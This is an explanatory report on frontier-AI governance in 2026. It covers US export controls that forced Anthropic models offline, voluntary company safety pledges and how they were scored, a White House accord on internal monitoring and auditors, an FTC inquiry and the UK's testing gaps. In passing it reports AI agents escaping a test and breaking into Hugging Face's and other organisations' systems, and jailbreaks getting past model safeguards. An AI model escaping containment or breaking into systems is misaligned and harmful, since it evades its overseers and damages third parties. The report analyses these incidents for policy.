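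In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein reads as a sign that lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. He still calls the legal framework "facially plausible", while the Harvard essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". These views differ less than the wording suggests, because the government clearly had the power to send letters of this kind and to control the weights, but had much weaker grounds for requiring a license whenever a foreigner asked the model a question.

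Challengers can also invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A chatbot's answers are text, and the Constitution makes it hard for the government to require a license before people publish or receive text. The law behind many economic sanctions bars controls on "informational materials" for related reasons. The export-control act has no such clause, but its regulations exempt software that is already widely available.

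A challenger could combine that exemption with the argument about release, saying that either access to Fable does not reveal its technology, so nothing was released, or it does, so Anthropic had already revealed it to hundreds of millions of people and the exemption might apply. The government could answer that access under a contract is not publication. The argument also would not help with Mythos 5, which few people could use. The constitutional question of whether model weights are speech is also open. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the answer unclear but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway.

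### The customer's lawsuit

On 23 June an American legal-technology company, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in the federal district court in Washington, DC. It had a contract to use Fable 5 and had built its platform on the model. Legion asked the court to cancel the directive and signaled that it would seek an injunction in the meantime, according to The Next Web (2026). It argues that the directive exceeded the export-control and emergency-powers statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also relies on the protection for informational materials.

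The government withdrew the controls a week later. By early December 2026 there was no public report of a ruling or dismissal in *Legion Legaltech v. United States*. The government can now argue that the court has nothing left to cancel. Legion could reply that Lutnick might send another letter at any time and withdraw it before a judge could rule. If the court accepts the government's argument, the legality of the June order will stay unsettled, and officials could use the same power again.

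Courts do review national security claims, but they reach different conclusions. In February the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A California judge ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In a parallel case, a divided appeals court in Washington found that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Anthropic on security grounds (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). These rulings came months after the dispute began, so a developer that can expect its model back within three weeks has more to gain from negotiating than from suing.

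### The case for calling it licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the administration has built a licensing system without saying so. No single step amounts to one, he says, but together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He repeated the argument in Lawfare in October, so the two publications count as one opinion. Others reached the same view separately. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the political right, described the order in June as an involuntary preapproval system presented as voluntary.

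The best evidence for this view is the order of events. Officials asked Anthropic to hold back a model, Anthropic refused, and the Commerce Department forced the model offline. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to limit a release, and OpenAI agreed. Anthropic also made a commitment about future releases to get its models back online. OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate, since it already restricted access to its cybersecurity model through its Daybreak program. But OpenAI said it limited the release because of the government's request, and Altman made clear the company had planned an open launch.

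The framework itself also gives developers reasons to take part. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy (2026) observes that a developer must ask to learn whether its model is covered, and that companies will want a say in who gets early access. Reddy adds that a laboratory might instead decline, betting that the government will not escalate. After June, that would be a risky bet for a leading developer.

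Defenders of the order can reply that nobody has to submit a model and that officials badly needed a regular way to see one. The America First Policy Institute describes the framework as a standard version of what companies were already doing, such as OpenAI's program for giving trusted cyber defenders early access. The institute expects the government to learn more about new capabilities, and sooner. De Mooy, a critic of the secrecy, accepts that reviewing models with advanced cyber abilities before release is reasonable in principle. *Trump Drew the Right Map* criticizes the order as too weak, because a voluntary system cannot bind a reckless developer or one that changes its mind.

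The order filled a gap, because CAISI's agreements set no threshold for concern and no common timetable. But participation is now optional mainly for companies the government is not worried about. Developers of open models are outside the framework, and Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out. For Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, "de facto licensing" is a fair description of the summer of 2026, though it rests on two episodes within a month. The description would be much less convincing if a leading developer released a covered model without consulting anyone and faced no consequences. By early December there was no public report of a leading developer trying this, and in September the largest companies signed another voluntary accord with the White House.

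The arrangement also doesn't give developers legal security, the main benefit of a license. Government testers spent weeks on Fable's safeguards before its launch, yet the Commerce Department acted against it days after release. Lutnick could still send OpenAI a letter at any time, despite the "green light" for GPT-5.6.

The government's power is also limited. Its order forced a worldwide withdrawal only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A developer that verified nationality could comply with a similar order by cutting off foreigners and continuing to serve Americans, who are just as able to misuse a dangerous model.

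### What a withdrawal costs

The June order probably cost Anthropic more than most fines under AI laws could. The hypothetical developer with revenue of $30 billion a year takes in about $1.56 billion in nineteen days. If a quarter of that came from the withdrawn models, and customers did not switch to older ones, the developer would lose about $390 million. This is less than half of the EU's maximum fine of $900 million, but it is 390 times New York's maximum for a first violation and more than 19,000 times South Korea's. The loss would also be immediate, unlike a fine.

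Withdrawing a model hurts the developer's customers as well as the developer, unlike a fine. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argues that the June order hurt cyber defenders who used the models, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. Hospitals, banks and universities that build on a frontier model now know that the government can force its withdrawal without notice.

A loss of $390 million looks large enough to stop the developer from skipping its month of safety tests, which would save it $100 million. But a penalty deters a breach only if committing the breach makes the penalty more likely. Let p₁ be the chance of a withdrawal if the developer skips the tests, p₂ the chance if it runs them, and L the loss. The threat deters when

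(p₁ − p₂) × L > G,

where G is again the gain. The formula used for fines assumed that p₂ was zero, because an honest regulator would not normally fine a company that had complied.

Published criteria would keep p₂ low. Suppose the chance of a withdrawal is 30 percent for a developer that skips the tests and 2 percent for one that runs them. Running the tests then saves the developer 28 percent of $390 million, or about $109 million, which is more than they cost. But if only the government knows the criteria, and a developer with thorough tests still faces a 20 percent chance, running them saves only $39 million. That is less than the tests cost, so the developer is better off skipping them, even though a withdrawal would be just as expensive as before.

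If the criteria are secret, the developer may also get more for its money by seeking good relations with the White House than by testing. If good relations cut the chance of a withdrawal by 15 percentage points, they would be worth about $59 million to the developer, more than the tests would be. The Brennan Center notes that some AI developers have made sizable donations to Trump or to projects related to him while lobbying for exemptions. Conner worries that officials could also use their discretion for partisan ends, for example by giving one political party early access to a model before an election and refusing it to the other.

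A developer cannot easily fix a problem that the government has not explained. Anthropic had to infer from conversations which jailbreak had alarmed officials. It objected that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new releases. The government may have had a narrower standard in mind, but it did not publish one. The decision may also have had few internal checks. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

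Officials can publish criteria without revealing secret methods. De Mooy points out that export rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. De Mooy proposes that the government do the same for AI and allow a model's release when the review period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power. A developer would get written reasons, with secret details removed, and could appeal to another authority.

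Such procedures take time, and a government that believes a model is helping attackers break into power grids cannot wait for a full hearing. The June letter took effect the same evening. An emergency power could work as quickly while still requiring officials to give reasons within days and having the order lapse unless a court or a second agency confirmed it. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process, and several bills in Congress would create such a power.

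## Public pledges by AI companies and how far they are kept

Leading AI companies have made several public pledges to governments since 2023, for instance to guard their model weights or hire an auditor. Outsiders usually have to take a company's word that it is keeping such a pledge, whereas an agreement with CAISI gives officials a model to test. Most of the evidence about whether the companies kept their pledges comes from what they have published about themselves.

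### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to search their models for dangerous abilities by attacking them (red-teaming), share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four concerned labels for AI-generated sound and images, public reports on what models can do, research on social risks, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that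 nobody set up a way to monitor the promises.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers made a more specific promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each signatory pledged to publish a safety framework setting out the level at which it considered risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025 (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The three state laws and the EU's Code of Practice have since incorporated the Seoul promise.

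### What the scores measure

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence that the company had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, which would also have caused trouble for a regulator trying to enforce the same text.

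| Signed | Average | Scores by company (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 69.0% | OpenAI 83.3, Anthropic 80.0, Google 76.7, Microsoft 73.3, Amazon 66.7, Meta 66.7, Inflection 36.7 |
| September 2023 | 44.6% | IBM 53.3, Nvidia 50.0, Salesforce 50.0, Cohere 43.4, Adobe 36.7, Palantir 36.7, Scale AI 36.7, Stability AI 36.7 |
| July 2024 | 13.3% | Apple 13.3 |

The average across all 16 companies was 53 percent. The July 2023 group had only two more months than the September group to publish evidence, so extra time explains little of the difference between their scores. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores are weak evidence of whether the pledge changed any company's behavior, because OpenAI, for example, might have hired red-teamers anyway.

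The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but its company scores fit the lower figure.) The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, for their testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps market the models.

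Stelling and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI examined what the safety frameworks commit companies to. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it organizes its decisions. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

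The researchers acknowledge that this is a severe standard for a young industry. But they calculated that a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent, so companies could triple the median score by copying one another. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20 percent and matching the best practice would earn 75 percent.

The low scores reflect how vague the frameworks are. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. Several judged risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Some had also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. Vague wording matters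 more now that states can punish a developer for breaking its framework, because a company that says only that it "may consider" a pause does not break its framework by never pausing.

Both studies score companies on their published documents, so a score can be too low or too high. A company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose it scores zero, even though it may have a good security reason for not doing so. Companies can also get full marks for a good policy that they ignore. If the hypothetical developer skipped its month of safety testing and left its published policies unchanged, its score in both studies would stay the same.

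OpenAI had the highest White House score, yet in September 2026 The New York Times reported that the company's leaders had dismissed safety concerns raised by their own staff, months before OpenAI models broke into other organizations' computers (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The report suggests that a company can document its safety work better than its rivals and still handle a serious warning badly, but it does not establish that OpenAI broke a particular promise from 2023.

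### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

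Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into other systems,
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether someone fixes the problems,
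- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls, and
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The accord covers training, so it applies before a model is released. It also addresses weak internal audit, on which Stelling and colleagues had scored seven of the twelve frameworks zero a year earlier. The 2023 commitments did not include monitoring, whereas three of the accord's four layers are checks.

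All of this checking happens inside the company or on its behalf. The wording quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sends the reports to the board committee and does not require companies to publish them or give them to the government. After studying the 2023 pledges, Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise and publicly verifiable. The accord calls for "robust" controls without defining the word, and customers cannot confirm that a company has them.

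The accord also sets no penalty and names no enforcer. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was a start. David Sacks said that, thanks to Trump, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

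The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies met and agreed on some. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

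The dates make some breaches easy to spot, because from 1 January anyone can ask a signatory for the name of its auditor. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The hypothetical developer could meet every listed date without running its month of tests.

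### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it a path toward a self-regulation standard and "in many ways a positive step", but says it leaves questions open. There are good arguments for that view. Even Wang and colleagues, who criticize the 2023 pledges, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than limiting their legal risk, and use one approach across several countries. Self-regulation can also be quick. The signatories are due to have auditors three months after the signing, while Illinois will not require audits until 2028. Congress was deadlocked in September, so the realistic federal alternative to the accord was probably to have no auditors.

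The accord's main weakness is that each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the worst risks, and then announce a favorable report. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties, work to defined criteria and submit to outside quality reviews. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from such rules, but she is right that the accord contains none of these safeguards.

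Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they examine, but they work under professional standards and, for listed companies, a regulator that can punish them for a bad audit. An AI auditor under the accord has neither constraint and may want its contract renewed. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Biden, goes further, calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

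The choice of auditor could decide whether the hypothetical developer runs its tests. Suppose again that a public finding of missing tests would cost it $400 million in business. If the auditor had an 80 percent chance of finding and publishing the gap, the developer would lose $320 million on average by skipping the tests, more than the $100 million it would save. If it picked a firm with a narrow scope and only a 20 percent chance of exposing the gap, the expected loss would fall to $80 million, and skipping the tests would save money on average. If the report went only to the board, the developer might lose nothing.

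The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has even looser terms on outside testing. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), it promises outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Unlike the four layers of the White House accord, it commits signatories to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States and China did not join the Paris Call, and neither did Google and Meta, which both signed the accord.

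### How a promise can become enforceable

The accord creates no new legal requirements, but a company that breaks a public promise may violate older laws that aren't specific to AI. Section 5 of the FTC Act lets the FTC act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, and the FTC does not have to prove intent. The FTC would have an easy case against a developer that advertised yearly independent audits but had no auditor. A promise of "robust controls" carries much less legal risk because it is unclear what would prove it false.

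The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It first obtains an order, often through a settlement, and can seek penalties if the company later violates the order. Facebook, now Meta, accepted such an order in 2012 after the FTC charged it with breaking its privacy promises. Seven years later, in 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. State attorneys general can use similar laws, as California is doing in its suit against OpenAI.

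A government can also write a pledge into a contract when it buys AI services. If the developer breaks the pledge, the agency can withhold payment or cancel the contract. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly submits a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss. Suppose the hypothetical developer had a $200 million federal contract that required the month of tests, and it billed the government as if it had run them. If a court counted the whole price as the government's loss, the developer would owe $600 million, so a 17 percent chance of that outcome would deter it.

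Government buying power can hold a company to its pledge only if the officials buying the service want the pledge kept. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Defense Department instead used its buying power to press the company to drop its limits.

Investors may stand to lose more money than any regulator can demand in fines. Shareholders can sue a company that misled them about something important if they lose money when the truth comes out. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, and its leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Reuters reporting that Basu cites. At that value, a 1 percent fall in the share price would cost shareholders $20 billion, or 200 times what the hypothetical developer would save by skipping its tests.

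But such suits are hard to win. Investors must generally show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it, and courts often find broad statements about safety too vague to rely on. Companies also protect themselves with warnings. Anthropic said in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and, in a passage Duball quotes, that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". An investor who bought shares after reading this could hardly claim surprise if a model caused harm. The warning would be a weaker defense if Anthropic had told investors that it ran a test when its managers knew it had not.

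These older laws mostly punish companies for what they have said, so a developer that promises nothing faces much less legal risk under them. Like the state laws, they also give developers a reason to make vague promises rather than precise ones.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC is now investigating whether AI companies have broken consumer protection law. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported that the agency sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to an Axios source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The marketing material matters because the FTC would build a deception case by comparing a company's statements to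 customers with its own records.

OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the FTC (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On 26 October, the agency demanded that Anthropic executives testify, the same day the company was pitching its share sale to investors (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). People at other AI companies have received similar demands.

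The subpoenas are civil investigative demands, which the FTC uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. They do not mean it has found a violation. If a company refuses to answer, the FTC can ask a court to compel it. The investigation could end with no action, a settlement or a suit. A settlement may matter most for safety, because FTC orders often last 20 years and can require regular outside assessments. Such an order could legally require one company to have the auditor that is voluntary under the accord, with penalties for dismissing or misleading the auditor.

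The FTC has no power to license models or to require safety tests before every release. It must connect a safety failure to a misleading statement or an unfair practice that harmed consumers. Andrew Ferguson, now the agency's chair, took a narrow view of unfairness as a commissioner two years ago. He dissented from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, arguing that the law requires proof of substantial injury that consumers could not avoid. He also warned against punishing a developer for what others might do with a general-purpose tool, as Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*.

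A company could cite that dissent against the FTC. If an AI agent broke into another firm's servers during a test, the victim would be a business, and the developer's own customers might not have been harmed. The FTC, which now holds companies responsible for what their agents do, could answer that the agent acted for the developer and that nobody else misused it. That would address who is to blame, but the FTC would still have to prove an injury. A deception case would avoid some of this difficulty if the subpoenaed records contradicted a specific claim about safeguards.

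The FTC has also shown that it can interpret "deception" broadly. In July 2026 it proposed a policy under which companies that "alter or steer" a model's answers to comply with state AI laws risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A developer could then face federal action for complying with Colorado's AI law. The proposal suggests that the agency will choose cases partly based on the administration's wider fight with the states, and that keeping its safety promises may not protect a company from FTC action.

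Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines with the companies. The six signatories therefore negotiate their voluntary commitments with an official whose agency is already investigating two of them and could investigate the rest. This gives them a reason to hire their auditors on time, even though the accord has no penalty for being late. By early December the FTC had announced no charges against OpenAI or Anthropic.

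## United Kingdom: voluntary testing and a statute still to be written

The United Kingdom tests frontier models through a government research body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no legal power to obtain them. The Labour Party promised a law on the most powerful developers before it won the 2024 election. The government, under its second prime minister since the election, had not published a bill by early December 2026.

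### Testing by consent

Rishi Sunak's government set up AISI in November 2023. Like CAISI, its American counterpart, the institute asks developers for access to a model, often before release, and looks for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026) put the institute's technical staff at over a hundred, compared with 36 people in the EU's unit for evaluating the most advanced models.

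A minister told Parliament that by January 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 models and companies were using its findings to strengthen their safeguards (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI's pre-release evaluations have found dozens of vulnerabilities. They add that it has drawn top technical people into government despite lower pay than in the private sector, and that AI safety non-profits around the world use its testing tools.

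In one early example, AISI and its American counterpart tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and found that they could routinely get around its safeguards. They published these results in November, when the model was already on sale.

AISI was also among the testers who found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 before its launch, but another company soon got past some of the model's safeguards. Expert testing can evidently miss weaknesses even when the developer cooperates fully, and a legal right of access to the model would not have changed that.

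### What the institute cannot require

AISI cannot compel developers to give it access to their models. In 2024 a Commons committee was concerned that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release. The committee urged the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators lacked the powers they needed, according to Professional Security's *MPs on AI*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that AISI's access to unreleased models, which its approach depends on, had been under threat.

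AISI also cannot require a developer to disclose an incident. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, then wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

AISI cannot stop a release. If its testers concluded that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the developer disagreed, they could warn ministers, but the developer could still release the model the next day. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, rejects the argument that AISI makes regulation of models unnecessary. Ritchie's reason is that AISI's job is to understand dangerous capabilities and advise the government about them.

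### The law promised in 2024

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, the first technology secretary under Keir Starmer, said Labour would work to make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory, according to ControlAI, which campaigns for strict AI laws. The government also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a bill that officials were then drafting to deal with the public-safety risks of frontier AI. According to press reports at the time, the bill's central idea was to make developers submit their models for testing before release.

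The consultation on the bill was repeatedly delayed. In evidence to a parliamentary committee, a critic said the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The critic expected this to be too narrow to deal with recent systems such as ChatGPT. In the January 2026 parliamentary debate, the minister called close collaboration with the laboratories "the best way to proceed". A government witness told another committee that "static forms of regulation" might not suit a technology that changes so fast.

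Starmer left office without introducing the bill. His successor, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for the bill, and gave the AI minister, Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table and a base in the Cabinet Office. The minister now has more influence, but the reorganization probably did not speed up the drafting. At the end of November, AISI's website still described the institute as part of the abolished department.

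In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes him saying at Labour's party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain.

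The lawyer John Buyers told Breese that this overstated the legal position. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law does not forbid it to train a model. Even if Narayan were right about training in the UK, copyright would be of little use against a company that trains a model abroad and sells it in the UK. The picture agency Getty dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image model because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK.

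### The announcements of 12 October

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes measures that Narayan announced on 12 October 2026. Most need money and staff but no new law.

| Measure | New law needed? |
|---|---|
| Extend two pilots that used frontier AI to find and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems | No |
| Evaluate the latest models at AISI | No, while developers consent |
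| Plan the response to serious incidents involving AI agents | No |
| Support the verification of claims about how companies develop and test AI | No, unless checks become compulsory |
| Look at how to identify and report near misses | Yes, if reporting is to be a duty |
| Explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services from AI risks, including loss of control | Yes |

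The two measures that could lead to legal duties are the least definite, since the government pledged only to "explore" one and "look at" the other. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not say what would make it necessary. He told developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but this is currently a request with no legal force.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest thing to a legislative vehicle. It would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, bring data centers and managed IT providers into scope, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The bill covers organizations that might be attacked, so if an escaped agent broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital would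 have to report it, but the agent's developer generally would not. If an agent escaped a test without reaching anyone else's systems, there would be no victim to report it, so near misses will go unreported unless developers have a duty to report them.

In his speech Narayan compared the present to the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little until 1833, when it created an inspectorate of four people. He concluded that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws, which is a fair point. AISI has far more experts than the inspectorate had, but the factory inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's permission, and AISI has no equivalent right.

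### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

Byrne's committee opened an inquiry in October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind and then heard from AISI, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its first report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), appeared on 18 November. The members, who come from three parties, praise AISI's work as invaluable but identify ten gaps in the UK's framework:

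- no definition of acceptable harms or thresholds for risk,
- no statutory power to obtain access to models,
- no independent verification of companies' safety claims,
- too little control over internal use, training and containment,
- no requirement to show evidence of safety before release,
- no mandatory incident reporting,
- no power to restrict or halt deployment,
- too few safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed,
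- inadequate liability and redress, and
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to close all ten. It argues that, while cooperation is voluntary, a developer can withhold an unreleased model, keep quiet about an incident or disregard AISI's assessment when its own is more favorable. In its view, a government accountable to Parliament should decide which risks society should accept.

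The committee's recommendation on model access would replace AISI's reliance on goodwill with a statutory power. Timing is the difficult part, because a power that applied only once a company offered its model in Britain would come too late for testing before release. Parliament could avoid this by making access a condition of offering the model to British customers, much as New York makes filing a condition of operating there. It would also have to decide how much access testers get. The EU's rules extend to a model's weights, while a right to "access" with no further definition might give testers little more than a paying customer has.

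The committee treats independent verification as a separate gap, since a government that can test a model still doesn't know whether the developer's own safety claims are true. Someone also has to check the developer's test logs and training records. Byrne later told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Anthropic may have had good security or commercial reasons, which a law could respect by letting a regulator read the full version while the public got the redacted one.

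The committee also hopes that AI assurance will become a British export, and the government wants the country to lead in verification. Firms paid by the developers they check would have the same conflict of interest as the auditors under the White House accord, so a verification law would need rules on who chooses and pays the checker.

The recommendation's effect on incident reporting would depend on how the law defined an incident. California requires reports, but its law did not cover the Hugging Face attack. A British law that covered near misses would include such cases, even some that harmed nobody. It would also produce many trivial reports unless it excluded cases such as an agent that tried to access a restricted system during a test, was blocked and gave up.

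The recommended power to restrict or halt deployment would settle the disagreement that AISI cannot settle now. An order could take effect within hours for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it would have to come before release for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. The committee lists irreversible releases as a separate gap and notes that Chinese developers are releasing more models with open weights.

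The committee doubts that any single approach will be enough. Besides targeted rules for known risks, it suggests a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. A general duty would cover dangers nobody has listed, but it would be as hard to apply as the EU's duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. Courts would need guidance on how much prevention is enough, which is probably why the committee's list of gaps begins with the lack of a definition of acceptable risk.

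Outside groups disagree about who should hold the powers. ControlAI would make AISI itself the regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it finds harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is concerned with harms such as discrimination and fake sexual images but finds a similar gap in regulation, because many regulators deal with some part of AI and none coordinates them. It also finds that developers are too free to pass liability on to the businesses that use their models.

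### The government's answer so far

The government has two months to respond to a committee's report, so its reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due in mid-January 2027. None had appeared by early December. The closest thing to a reply came on 30 November, when Byrne questioned Burnham about AI at the Liaison Committee, a panel of senior MPs.

Burnham read aloud parts of a letter he had just received from AISI's two directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls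 for global action*, 2026).

Burnham proposed four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks with rapid reporting of incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories, an idea similar to the use of resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Byrne replied that the principles resembled many of those in his committee's report.

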